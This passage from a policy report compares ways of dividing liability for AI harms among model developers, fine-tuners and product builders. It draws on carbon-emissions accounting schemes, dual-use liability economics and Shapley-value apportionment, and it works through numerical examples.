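With this equal split, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A minimum just above 0.375 does the most harm, cutting safety by about a quarter. A strict rule for the specialist improves safety but gives the general developer nearly all the profit. Rules for both firms make the product safer and leave both better off than with no rule. A simple promise between the firms wouldn't achieve this, because the specialist would gain by breaking it once the general developer had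 invested.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever costs take this squared form and both firms would have invested in safety and performance without a rule, some weak rule backfires, even if the firms can renegotiate their shares. In those simulations, however, only a narrow range of rules backfired, and the damage was modest. A wider range helped both firms, and a rule for the general developer alone never backfired.

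The result depends on several assumptions. Customers must pay for safety, or the firms would invest nothing in it. The specialist must be able to make up for whatever the general developer leaves out. That is doubtful for a firm like App, which may be unable to find or repair flaws inside Base's model. The result also assumes that the specialist can't reduce safety, although fine-tuning often does, and that there is only one general developer. Laufer and colleagues think competition could reduce the effect, because specialists would prefer suppliers that had already done more of the work.

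In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. He stresses that the model doesn't show whether liability is better than audits or taxes. But a negligence rule resembles a minimum standard, since a firm that meets it owes nothing, so a court that asked very little of integrators and nothing of base developers could plausibly produce the same effect. This is a reason to avoid weak duties that fall only on integrators, but not a reason to leave integrators unregulated.

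### Services that help both attackers and defenders

Perhaps a provider shouldn't always have to pay for all the harm it contributes to, even if it can. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans describes a provider that sells the same AI service to hackers looking for weaknesses, to targets repairing them, and to ordinary productive users.

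Liability raises the price of the service for attackers, defenders and productive users alike. Attackers and defenders then spend less on attack and defense, which saves resources without changing how often attacks succeed, but some productive users can no longer afford the service. A target that expects compensation also defends itself less, which makes attacks more profitable. Gans finds that if a monopolist supplies the service and access for cybersecurity stays fixed, partial liability can be best, but full liability never is, provided the service is worth offering.

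The answer changes if providers can add guardrails that stop attackers without hampering productive users. Under strong competition, society is then best off if every provider has them, but a provider may drop its guardrails if liability is too low. High liability can prevent this when there are enough productive users. A law requiring every provider to have guardrails makes liability redundant.

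*Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) adds the option of giving defenders a head start. For example, a bank can use an AI model to search its software for weaknesses before an attacker gets the same model. Liability makes the bank search harder, but an attacker who expects the bank to fix the weaknesses also hurries, so the extra defence can cost more than the harm it prevents. With a long enough head start, full liability becomes the best rule, although the losses from delaying everyone else's access may be too great.

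Both papers are theoretical, and their results depend on how attackers respond to prices and repairs, which is hard to measure. They give good reason to be cautious about full liability for a general tool that criminals misuse. They give much less reason for caution when a developer's medical model recommends a dangerous dose, because there is no attacker and reducing the error helps everyone.

### Should responsibility follow control?

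Many people would assign responsibility to whoever controlled the choice that led to the harm. *Responsibility follows control*, a dri.es post by Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal, makes this case. He argues that the Drupal project isn't responsible for a fraudulent website that someone builds with its code, but is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws. He would likewise hold model developers responsible for testing and release, hosting sites for accurate information about a model's origin, product builders for what an agent has permission to do, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve alcohol have different duties.

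Buytaert's principle is attractive because it requires each firm to do only what it can. He describes himself as firmly in favour of open weights, and the principle suits developers who release them, since they have little control over what happens to the weights after release.

The main objection is that firms can arrange to have little control. Laufer and colleagues give the example of Prodigy, an early American internet company that courts held liable for what its users posted because it moderated their posts, while its competitor CompuServe, which didn't moderate, escaped liability. Congress passed Section 230, which protects internet companies from much of this liability, partly because it worried that companies would stop moderating. Laufer and colleagues also point to Amazon, which has denied liability for fatal crashes involving its delivery contractors, although investigations found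 that its strict policies put those contractors under pressure.

To limit its liability, an AI developer could avoid monitoring its API so that it never learns about misuse, or release its weights so that it can't intervene. It could also control the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) shows how developers of medical AI can design the records that their future liability will depend on.

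The principle can still hold if control includes the decision to give control up. Buytaert partly agrees, since he treats release as a choice the developer is responsible for. *Delegation Rights* would make agent providers responsible for failing to keep required logs, so a missing record would no longer protect them. Labour regulators have taken a similar approach with "joint employment", under which a company that helps set contractors' terms shares the duties of an employer. Base could then be liable for releasing a model it knew was easy to misuse, even though it can't take the weights back, but it wouldn't be liable for every change Tuner made later.

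## How are emissions divided along a supply chain?

Climate researchers divide responsibility for carbon dioxide emissions using attribution schemes, which are general rules for dividing one total among several parties. Courts divide responsibility for a harm one case at a time, after hearing evidence about the firms involved, but nobody could do that for carbon dioxide because almost every product causes some of it, often in several countries. Every scheme divides the same total, which for 2026 should be about 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 from fossil fuels, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

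Suppose an Australian mine sells €200 worth of coal to a Chinese steelworks. Burning the coal to make a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of CO2. The steelworks sells the steel for €800 to a German carmaker, and a driver in Germany then buys the car for €20,000. These figures are illustrative and leave out all other emissions, including those from driving the car. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, a paper about a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, uses a similar example to show that the emissions from steel could be counted in at least three places, quite possibly in three countries.

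### Counting emissions where they happen

Under production-based accounting, a country is responsible for the emissions inside its borders, so China is responsible for all 2 tonnes. Governments use this rule for the national inventories they submit under the UN climate treaty, and Our World in Data notes that the international reporting guidelines follow it. Some researchers call this "territorial" accounting and reserve "production-based" for accounts that also assign emissions from international flights and shipping to the operator's country, as *City-level climate change mitigation in China* explains.

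Counting emissions where they occur is attractive mainly because a government can inspect, tax or close a steelworks on its own territory, and can usually find out how much coal it burned without asking another country. Foreign data still matter a little. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Global Combustion CO2 Accounting Neglects the Origin of Traded Fossil Fuels*, point out that coal from different countries releases different amounts of CO2, while inventories may apply domestic figures to imported coal. When they traced the fuels burned in 150 countries and regions in 2020 to their origins, the estimate of global emissions rose by 339 million tonnes, or about 1%. For India, a major importer, the discrepancy was more than 4%.

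A more serious objection is that production accounts ignore outsourcing. If Germany closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from China, its recorded emissions fall even if global emissions stay the same. Peters (2011) estimated that making traded goods and services caused 4.3 billion tonnes of CO2 in 1990, 20% of the world's emissions, and 7.8 billion tonnes in 2008, or 26%. By 2008, the net transfer of emissions from developing to developed countries through trade was six times the cuts achieved under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set targets for developed countries. Trade grew for many reasons, so climate policy need not have caused most of this transfer.

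### Counting emissions where people consume

Consumption-based accounting assigns the 2 tonnes to Germany, where the driver bought the car. Our World in Data's *Share of global CO₂ consumption-based emissions* (2026) gives the basic sum:

consumption-based emissions = production-based emissions − emissions in exports + emissions in imports

The idea of attributing emissions to the consumer goes back at least to the early 1990s. *From Production-Based to Consumption-Based National Emissions Inventories* (Peters, 2008) set out two ways of building consumption-based accounts for whole countries, and Steven Davis and Ken Caldeira published an influential set of these accounts in 2010. The rationale is that a steelworks would not have burned coal to make steel for a car if nobody had wanted the car. China made this argument in climate negotiations in 2009, when about a fifth of its emissions came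 from producing exports.

Denmark adopted part of the idea earlier because its emissions depend on the weather in other countries. It imports hydropower from Norway and Sweden in wet years and exports electricity from its own coal plants in dry years. Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007) report in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility* that the official Danish inventory corrected for this trade.

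### Tracing emissions with an input-output table

Calculating the emissions in an import is harder than the formula suggests. The carmaker needs steel, but the steelworks may need trucks, and making those trucks takes more steel. The economist Wassily Leontief developed a method that adds up all these rounds at once:

emissions = f × L × y, where L = (I − A)^−1

Here f lists each industry's emissions per euro of output, and y is final demand, meaning what households, governments and other final users buy. The table A gives the amount each industry buys from every other industry to produce a euro of output. L, the Leontief inverse, equals I + A + A² + A³ + ..., where I is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1 for tables. The terms represent, in order, the final products, the supplies needed to make them, the supplies needed to make those supplies, and so on.

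Take an economy with two industries, Chinese steel and German vehicles. Each euro of vehicles requires €0.04 of steel, as in the example of the €20,000 car. Suppose each euro of steel also requires €0.10 of German trucks. If German drivers buy €99.6 million worth of cars, the two outputs, in millions of euros, have to satisfy

steel = 0.04 × vehicles

vehicles = 99.6 + 0.1 × steel

The solution is €4 million of steel and €100 million of vehicles, including €0.4 million of trucks for the steelworks. The Leontief inverse gives the same outputs. According to its vehicles column, each euro of final demand for vehicles requires about €0.0402 of steel and €1.004 of vehicles, and both are multiplied by the final demand of €99.6 million.

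The steelworks emits 2.5 kg of CO2 per euro of output. If the vehicle factory emits 0.02 kg per euro, the total is

(2.5 × 4 million) + (0.02 × 100 million) = 12 million kg

or 12,000 tonnes. A production account gives China 10,000 tonnes and Germany 2,000. A consumption account gives Germany all 12,000. The trucks don't count as Chinese consumption, because the steelworks uses them to make steel that ends up in German cars.

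Real tables work in the same way but have a row for every industry in every country. They need a lot of foreign data, and the method assumes that each industry's product is uniform. For example, it may assign a country that exports only medicines the average emissions of the whole chemical industry. Peters thought this greater uncertainty could make consumption accounts difficult to use directly in climate policy.

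### Crediting cleaner exports

Consumption accounts also give exporters little reason to clean up. If the Chinese steelworks halves its emissions, Germany's account falls by a tonne and China's stays at zero. Kander, Jiborn and colleagues (2015), in *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, propose three conditions for a good national account:

- It should respond to things a country can influence.
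- A country shouldn't be able to improve its own account by raising global emissions.
- All the national accounts should add up to the global total.

Production and consumption accounts add up correctly but fail the first two conditions. To improve on them, Kander and colleagues change how a country subtracts its exports. It still counts imports at their actual emissions, but it subtracts exports at the world average for traded goods from that industry:

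technology-adjusted emissions = production-based emissions + actual emissions in imports − exports × world average emissions per unit

The reasoning is that if China didn't export the steel, another country probably would, and the average is a fair guess at how much that country would emit.

Suppose China and Sweden each sell Germany a tonne of steel, and that these are the world's only steel exports. The Chinese steel causes 2 tonnes of CO2 and the Swedish steel 1.2, so the average is 1.6. The last column shows the accounts after Sweden cuts its emissions to 0.8 tonnes, which lowers the average to 1.4.

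| Tonnes of CO2 | Consumption-based | Technology-adjusted | Technology-adjusted, after Sweden's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sweden | 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Germany | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Total | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Sweden now gets credit for its clean steel, but only half the credit it should get for the new cut, because its own exports are part of the average. China's account gets worse although China did nothing. Kander and colleagues accept that their method understates the effect of better technology, and so doesn't fully meet the second condition. The problem is small for a country with a small share of world exports.

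When the method was applied to 40 countries and 35 industries, the EU's technology-adjusted emissions were lower than both its production-based and consumption-based emissions. Its consumption-based emissions were higher than its production-based ones, and at least part of that gap came from Europe's cleaner production rather than from outsourcing. The United States remained a net importer of emissions after the adjustment, and China's adjusted figure fell between its production and consumption figures. Because the data covered only 35 industries, some of Europe's apparent advantage may come from exporting different products within an industry rather than making the same products more cleanly.

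In *Towards a more effective climate policy on international trade*, Dietzenbacher, Cazcarro and Arto prefer a separate system of credits and penalties, with amounts that depend on how much trade has reduced global CO2 emissions.

### Counting the fuel or the income

Extraction-based accounting assigns the 2 tonnes to Australia because the carbon came out of the ground there. *The Supply Chain of CO2 Emissions* (Davis, Peters and Caldeira, 2011) makes a largely administrative case for this method. Fossil fuels come from relatively few places, and relatively few companies extract and refine them, so regulating emissions at the mine, well or refinery might cost less and leave fewer opportunities for leakage than regulating them at millions of chimneys and exhaust pipes. But a mining company has little influence over how efficiently a steelworks burns its coal.

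Davis and colleagues also expect that if every tonne of CO2 had to be priced somewhere along the supply chain, countries such as Australia, China and Germany would compete to collect the revenue.

Income-based accounting asks who earned money from the activity that caused the emissions. Other researchers had already developed the method under the name "downstream responsibility", but Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, thought the old name hid the rationale, which is that those who benefit from emissions should answer for them. They calculate a figure for each industry:

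downstream emissions per euro = own emissions per euro + (share of sales to each industry × that industry's downstream emissions per euro), added up over all its customers

The steelworks has a figure of 2.5 kg, since the carmaker it supplies emits nothing in this example. The mine also emits nothing, but it sells all its coal to the steelworks, so its figure is 2.5 kg too. Multiplying each figure by the income earned at that stage gives 2.5 × 200 = 500 kg for Australia and 2.5 × 600 = 1,500 kg for China. Germany is assigned no emissions because the carmaker's work comes after them and so doesn't enable them.

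If a government taxed people on this basis, a shareholder in a coal plant would pay more than someone who had invested the same amount in a farm. A fuel exporter could reduce the emissions counted against it by selling only to countries that burn fuel efficiently. A mine can choose its customers this way, but if its old customers buy coal from someone else, total emissions won't fall.

### How much the choice of account matters

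Marques and colleagues compared production, consumption and income accounts for 112 countries and regions in 2004. The table shows some of their results in millions of tonnes of CO2.

| Country | Production-based | Consumption-based | Income-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 315 | 305 | 377 |
| China | 4,071 | 3,147 | 3,451 |
| Germany | 599 | 804 | 734 |
| Norway | 52 | 47 | 143 |
| Switzerland | 27 | 72 | 60 |
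| United States | 4,879 | 5,512 | 4,650 |

Of the three countries in the car example, Australia has its highest total under the income account, China under production and Germany under consumption, as an outsider would expect. Norway's total changes the most between accounts. Norway gets nearly all its electricity from hydropower and looks clean under the production and consumption accounts, but its oil and gas exports nearly triple its total under the income account, to about 31 tonnes per person, the highest in the world.

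More recent data show the same pattern for rich importers, though they don't cover all three accounts. *Beyond the Border*, from the Institute for European Environmental Policy, puts the EU's consumption-based emissions at 4.0 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, 21% more than it emits within its borders. *The 2024 report of the Lancet Countdown on health and climate change* groups countries by the UN's Human Development Index. In 2022, the top group had 19.9% of the world's people but 48.1% of consumption-based CO2 emissions, and it was the only group whose consumption accounted for more emissions than its production.

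According to Stone's *Study*, emissions linked to trade now make up more than a fifth of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and have grown faster than total emissions since 1995. Peters's figure of 26% for 2008 covered only CO2, so the two figures don't show that the share has fallen.

### Scopes 1, 2 and 3

Companies report emissions differently than countries do. Most use the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. The World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development publish this set of standards.

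| Scope | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emissions from sources the company owns or controls | The steelworks burns coal |
| 2 | Emissions from generating the electricity, heat, steam or cooling it buys | A power plant supplies the carmaker |
| 3 | All other emissions up and down its supply chain | The carmaker buys steel, and the mine's customer burns its coal |

The same 2 tonnes of CO2 therefore appear in three reports. The steelworks lists them under Scope 1, the carmaker under Scope 3 as part of the goods it bought, and the mine under Scope 3 as emissions from customers' use of the product it sold. Anyone who added up the three reports would get 6 tonnes. A car rental company that bought the car would report the same 2 tonnes again.

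The standards deliberately allow this double counting. Scope 3 is meant to help a company find every emission it might influence, and all three companies here have some influence: the steelworks can replace its furnace, the carmaker can use less steel or find a cleaner supplier, and the mine can choose its customers. Double counting does no harm when each company uses its figures to track its own progress, but it becomes a serious problem if a government wants to divide a national target among companies or charge them for their shares of the total.

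Lenzen and colleagues illustrate double counting with the ecological footprint of a jar of food, which is the area of land needed to make it. The sand mine, glassmaker, jar maker and food company together use 8.8 hectares. If these four and the final consumer each report their whole upstream footprint, the reports add up to 42.6 hectares.

Three common ways of dividing emissions along a supply chain each meet only two of three aims. The aims are to cover companies as well as consumers, to avoid double counting, and to include the product's whole life cycle. Production accounts leave out part of the life cycle, consumption accounts leave out companies, and full supply chain reports from everyone count some emissions more than once.

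### Dividing emissions by value added

Gallego and Lenzen developed the mathematics of shared responsibility in their 2005 paper, *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility*. Each firm takes the emissions passed on by its suppliers, adds its own, keeps a share and passes the rest to its customers. The result is a production account if every firm keeps everything, and a consumption account if every firm passes everything on. The allocated emissions also add up to the correct total for any shares in between, but Gallego and Lenzen didn't settle what the shares should be.

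An equal split, in which each firm keeps half of the emissions that reach it and passes on the rest, is easy to manipulate. Of the 2 tonnes that reach the steelworks, it keeps 1, and the carmaker and the driver get 0.5 each. If a trader buys the steel and resells it at the same price, the trader takes 0.5 tonnes and the carmaker and the driver get 0.25 each, although nothing physical has changed. A carmaker could therefore halve its share by setting up a subsidiary to buy its steel.

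Lenzen and colleagues therefore tie the share to value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services:

share kept = 1 − α = v / (x − T)

Here α is the share passed on, v is value added and x is gross output. T is trade within the same industry, so x − T is net output. For a single firm, net output is roughly its sales to others.

1. The steelworks adds €600 of value to coal worth €200, and sells the steel for €800. It keeps 600/800, or 75%, of the 2 tonnes, which is 1.5 tonnes, and passes on 0.5.
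2. The carmaker pays €800 for steel and, say, €14,200 for other parts, so it adds €5,000 to a car worth €20,000. It keeps 25% of the 0.5 tonnes, or 0.125, and passes on 0.375.
3. The driver is the final consumer and gets the remaining 0.375 tonnes.

The mine has no share because it emitted nothing and this version of the rule passes responsibility only downstream. A trader who adds no value keeps no share either, so adding such a trader to the chain no longer changes the other shares.

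The table compares all five schemes for the car.

| Tonnes of CO2 | Australia | China | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Consumption-based | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Extraction-based | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Income-based | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Shared by value added | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

In 2006 João Rodrigues and colleagues proposed another compromise, which averages the consumption and income accounts and would give Germany 1 tonne, China 0.75 and Australia 0.25. Lenzen and colleagues object that averaging treats buyers and sellers as if they had equal power, which they seldom do.

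### How well does value added measure control?

Lenzen and colleagues chose value added partly because a firm that adds a lot of value has usually transformed its inputs a great deal, so it probably has more control over how it makes the product. This is plausible on average, but value added can be a very poor measure of control in particular cases. If the price of steel doubled and coal stayed at €200, the steelworks would keep 1,400/1,600, or 87.5%, of its emissions instead of 75%. Its responsibility would rise to 1.75 tonnes although it ran the same furnace in the same way.

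The rule also leaves some heavy polluters with little responsibility. An industry that does great damage while producing something cheap adds little value, so it passes most of the responsibility to its customers. Lenzen and colleagues defend this by arguing that the customers' demand drives the damage. This defence is weak if the polluter could have prevented the damage at little cost.

A merger can also change how emissions are divided if some of them arise after the first of the merged stages. Lenzen and colleagues report a proof that combining the stages of a simple chain leaves the result unchanged, but it can't hold in this case. If the steelworks bought the mine, the merged company would add €800 of value to steel worth €800. It would keep all 2 tonnes, and Germany's share would fall from 0.5 tonnes to zero. A company that wants to pass on more of its emissions would therefore do better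 to buy its coal from a separate firm.

Temurshoev and Miller, in *Distance-based shared responsibility*, suggest basing the shares on an industry's average distance along the supply chain from its basic inputs. Critics whom Lenzen and colleagues consulted preferred operating surplus, roughly a firm's profit, because it shows how much the firm can afford to spend on reducing the damage. Either measure would divide the car's emissions differently, and neither directly measures how much control a firm has.

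When Lenzen and colleagues tried the idea on Australian organisations, many of the objections were practical. One organisation had already accepted responsibility for all its upstream emissions and published targets for reducing them. It feared that switching to a method that suddenly lowered its total would look suspicious. Campaign groups that had spent years persuading shoppers to feel responsible for conditions in gold mines might not want to tell them they were only partly responsible. Other organisations didn't mind which formula the experts chose, as long as it became an accepted standard and gave comparable results.

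## How would the same methods divide responsibility for AI risk?

Applying the emissions formulas to AI requires a total to divide. In this example, the total is all the harm that App's medical product will cause in an average year, set at 100 units of risk. Base, Tuner and App all contributed to the product, and its customers decide how to use it. None of the laws described so far divides AI risk by these formulas, so the legal counterparts below are loose analogies and the shares are illustrations.

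### Who would answer under each scheme

| Scheme | Who answers for the risk | In the example | Nearest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based | Whoever trains the model | Base, and Tuner for its own training | California's duties on frontier developers |
| Consumption-based | Whoever sells or uses the product in the regulated market | App and its customers | EU product liability for manufacturers and importers |
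| Extraction-based | Suppliers of chips and cloud computing | Base's suppliers | US export controls and the proposed customer checks |
| Income-based | Whoever profits | All the firms, including suppliers | California's revenue test, and liability by market share |
| Shared | Everyone in the chain | All the firms and the customers | Joint and several liability, once the firms settle their shares |

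The EU's AI Act combines production and consumption accounting. Its duties usually fall on the firm that trained the model, but only once the model reaches the EU market. This lets the EU regulate Base, whereas under a pure production account only Base's own country could, and it has no AI rules. If Base's licence excludes the EU, the duties move to App and the scheme becomes a consumption account.

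The case for regulating chip and cloud suppliers is mostly administrative, as it is for coal mines. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes customer checks only above a compute threshold, to cover the most advanced models with little burden on the rest of the industry. But no practical threshold would catch Tuner's one-dollar job of removing a model's refusals. Voluntary checks can fail too. Brown compares AI with the electronics industry, where Brazilian police found in 2021 that illegally mined gold may have ended up in phones and tablets despite manufacturers' codes of conduct for suppliers.

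Market-share liability is an American doctrine for cases where several companies sold the same harmful product and nobody can tell whose product injured the victim. Each company pays according to its share of sales. In his introduction to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Bruno Deffains argues that the doctrine offers victims a form of insurance but is far from guaranteeing that companies take the right precautions. It would suit AI badly, because models differ and a careful developer with large sales would pay more than a reckless one with small sales.

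### Dividing the risk by value added

Under the value-added rule, each firm keeps a share of the risk equal to its value added divided by its sales, and passes on the rest. Suppose the 100 units begin with Base.

1. Base spends €400,000 on chips, cloud services and data, and sells its model to Tuner for €1 million. It added 60% of the price, so it keeps 60 units and passes on 40.
2. Tuner sells its version to App for €1.25 million. It added 20% of the price, so it keeps 8 of the 40 units and passes on 32.
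3. App sells the product for €2.5 million. It added half the price, so it keeps 16 units.
4. App's customers bear the other 16.

If the customer is a clinic, its 16 units could represent a duty to check the product's answers. That share shouldn't reduce an injured patient's compensation by 16%, since the patient didn't choose the product.

The rule works well when a company splits. If App divided its work between two companies, the two would still have 16 units in total, whatever price one charged the other.

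It works badly when it is unclear where the risk begins. Carbon dioxide leaves a particular chimney, but a model harms nobody until someone uses it, so the 100 units could just as well start with App. App and its customers would then bear 50 each, and Base nothing. An income account that also starts with App would give Base's suppliers 16, Base 24, Tuner 10 and App 50. Base's share is therefore 60, 24 or nothing, and no measurement could show which is right.

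Suppose instead that Tuner removes the model's refusals, and that Base and Tuner each create half the risk, or 50 units. Base keeps 30 units and passes on 20. That gives Tuner 70, of which it keeps 14 and passes on 56, which App and its customers split equally. Tuner keeps much less risk than it created, while App's share rises from 16 units to 28 although App did nothing new.

The rule doesn't work for free models. If Base gives its weights away, it has no sales and so no sensible share. If it therefore passes on all 100 units, it sheds its responsibility just by not charging. Tuner then keeps all 100, because Tuner pays nothing for the model and its whole price counts as value added.

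### Dividing the risk by cause

A causal division assigns responsibility by how much danger each firm added, not by prices. Suppose the yearly chance of serious harm depends on which firms' work is in the product.

| Work in the product | Yearly chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| Base only | 1% |
| Base and Tuner | 3% |
| Base and App | 2% |
| Base, Tuner and App | 10% |
| Any combination without Base | 0% |

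The jump to 10% could happen if Tuner made the model less cautious about doses and App removed the doctor who would have noticed.

How much App adds depends on what is already there. It adds 1 percentage point to Base's model alone, but 7 points to Tuner's version. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this problem in 1953. The Shapley value is the average of what a party adds over every order in which the parties could join:

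share = average of (risk after the firm joins − risk before it joins)

| Order of joining | Base adds | Tuner adds | App adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Tuner, App | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Base, App, Tuner | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Tuner, Base, App | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Tuner, App, Base | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| App, Base, Tuner | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| App, Tuner, Base | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

If the harm would cost €10 million, the expected loss is €1 million a year, of which Base would be responsible for €450,000, Tuner for €300,000 and App for €250,000.

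Dividing the 10 points into parts gives the same answer. Base causes 1 point alone. Another 2 points require both Base's and Tuner's work, 1 requires both Base's and App's, and 6 require the work of all three. The Shapley value splits each part equally among the firms needed for it, so Base gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5.

Researchers have already used this method on emissions. *Incentives and Emission Responsibility Allocation in Supply Chains* applies it to supply chains in which a leading company, such as Walmart, wants its suppliers to cut emissions. *A unified cooperative model for environmental costs in supply chains* (Ciardiello, Genovese and Simpson, 2018) applies it to a simple chain like the one from Base to App. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (2025) uses it to divide a grid's emissions between power plants and the people who use the electricity.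 *Consistent Allocation of Emission Responsibility in Fossil Fuel Supply Chains* recommends a rival formula, the nucleolus, which gives priority to whichever group of parties has the strongest complaint about its share.

### What courts already do

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that meets three conditions, as H. Peyton Young proved in 1985. The shares add up to the total. Parties that contribute equally get equal shares. And if a party's contribution to every combination stays the same or grows, its share can't fall.

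*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses the method to divide blame, and also includes the cost of preventing the outcome. In its example, a committee of seven votes down a bill that everyone wanted to pass. A member whose cost of switching sides was 2,000 gets a blame score of 0.073, and one whose cost was 500 gets 0.120. A similar adjustment would raise Tuner's share if Tuner could have prevented the harm at low cost.

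Ferey and Dehez start from two limits they think any fair award should respect. No party or group of parties should pay less than the damage it would have caused alone, or more than the damage that would have been avoided without it. In App's case these limits rule out very little, since Base's share could be anywhere from 1 to 10 points, Tuner's from 0 to 8 and App's from 0 to 7.

Courts choose within such limits by considering fault. In *Webb v Barclays Bank*, a 2001 English case, a bank employee who had had polio fell on the bank's forecourt, and a hospital then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The court assessed damages at £53,945 for the fall and £112,008 for the amputation. It made the bank responsible for all of the first sum and 25% of the second, because the hospital was much more to blame for the amputation. The bank's share was £81,947. An ordinary Shapley value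 would have split the second sum equally and made the bank's share £109,949.

Ferey and Dehez show that the judges' award is a weighted Shapley value, though the judges didn't use game theory. In this kind of division, some parties take more than an equal share of the joint damage. Ferey and Dehez find the same logic in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Under it, courts should divide the damage by cause as far as possible, then assign percentages of responsibility for each part that they can't divide further.

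A court could treat Tuner the same way. If Tuner knowingly removed safeguards, and the court gave it three times the weight of each of the other firms, Tuner would be responsible for 5.1 of the 10 points, Base for 3.2 and App for 1.7.

### Counting the same risk more than once

A simpler causal test measures how much risk would disappear without each firm. Removing Base would avert 10 points, removing Tuner 8 and removing App 7. These add up to 25 points, though the product has only 10, because the test counts the joint risk once for every firm that was necessary for it.

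The test can also count a risk zero times. Suppose Base's model learned the wrong dose in training, and App's database contains the same wrong dose. Correcting only one of them changes nothing, so neither firm is a necessary cause. The Shapley value would give each firm half. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a larger version, in which 100 fishermen share a lake and overfishing by any ten kills all the fish. If everyone expects at least ten others to overfish, each can say that restraint would have made no difference.

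Double counting is wrong for dividing a bill, but it can give firms a stronger incentive to reduce risk. Suppose Tuner could undo its contribution for €500,000 a year. This would cut the risk from 10% to 2% and save €800,000 in expected harm, so Tuner should do it. But its Shapley share is only €300,000, so it would rather pay that. If each firm had to pay for all the harm its removal would avert, Tuner would face an €800,000 charge, so it would undo its contribution. At the original 10% risk, the three firms would together owe €2.5 million a year for an expected loss of €1 million.

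Caro, Corbett and colleagues (2011), in *Carbon-Optimal and Carbon-Neutral Supply Chains*, reach the same conclusion about emissions that several companies produce jointly. To get the best effort from every company, the companies' shares have to add up to more than the total emissions, so the paper calls the usual attempt to avoid double counting "misguided" for setting incentives. Ferey and Dehez accept that the best incentives can require shares that exceed the total, but object that firms would pay for more than they had caused. Victims would also get too much unless someone else kept the excess.

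Lando and Schweizer (2021) show in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* that Shapley shares give everyone the right incentive under a negligence rule, provided that the parties act at the same time. But firms in an AI supply chain act one after another, and a court would have to know what care each should have taken.

The problem is smaller for duties to prevent harm. Base, Tuner and App can all have a duty to test for the same dangerous dose without anyone paying twice, much as three companies can report the same tonne of carbon dioxide and all try to reduce it. It makes sense to let regulatory duties overlap, and to require that shares add up to 100% only when someone has to pay.

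### What a causal division requires

Three firms can form eight combinations, counting the one with nobody in it, and ten firms can form 1,024. Testing the combinations is manageable for a small chain. A tester can put the same medical questions to Base's original model and Tuner's version, each with and without App's instructions. But this covers only faults that show up in tests, and a cyberattack that might happen once in 20 years won't show up.

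The assumption that there is no risk without Base also needs defending. App could have used a rival's model, and if that model had the same flaw, removing Base would not avert any risk. Thompson's answer to "someone else would have done it" applies here too, so the comparison should leave out other developers who might have stepped in. Leaving them out is a judgement about fairness that testing cannot settle.

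Investigators also need records of who did what. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a table that scores each party from 0 to 1 for each harmful event on several dimensions of responsibility, with recorded weights. It argues that the table still works without full records because it can at least identify the parties. Identifying them helps a victim decide whom to sue, but it doesn't show how much each party owes.

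A firm could also manipulate the Shapley value. Suppose Base moves an essential stage of training into a separate company. Each company's share is then 3 points, so together they answer for 6 instead of 4.5. But if the new company has no assets to pay with, Base answers for only 3. To prevent this, a regulator would have to treat companies under common ownership as one party, as California does when it adds up revenue.

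### How the schemes compare

The last row of the table is the simple test in which each firm answers for whatever its removal would avert.

| Scheme | Completeness | Double counting | Data needed | Incentive to take care | Resistance to splitting and relocation | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production-based | Leaves out integrators and users | No | Training records | Strong for developers only | Weak, as training can move or be divided | Ignores choices made after training |
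| Consumption-based | Leaves out foreign developers | No | Sales, and what went into each product | Strong for sellers that can pay | Good against relocation, poor against thinly funded sellers | Burdens firms that may know least |
| Extraction-based | Leaves out everyone who shapes the model | No | Records from a few suppliers | Weak, as suppliers can only refuse customers | Good while there are few suppliers, poor against resellers | Burdens firms with little influence |
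| Income-based | Leaves out developers that earn nothing | No | Company accounts | Weak, as shares follow income | Good against splitting, poor against moving profits | Those who gain pay |
| Value added | Leaves out firms upstream of the risk | No | Accounts, and where the risk begins | Weak, as shares follow prices | Good against splitting, poor against free release | Can favour a cheap but dangerous firm |
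| Shapley value | Covers every firm that adds risk | No | The risk of every combination | Moderate, and better with a negligence rule | Poor unless affiliates count as one firm | Good if courts can adjust for fault |
| Risk averted by removal | Misses risks that have two sufficient causes | Yes | The risk without each firm | Strong | Good against splitting | Firms can pay more than the harm |

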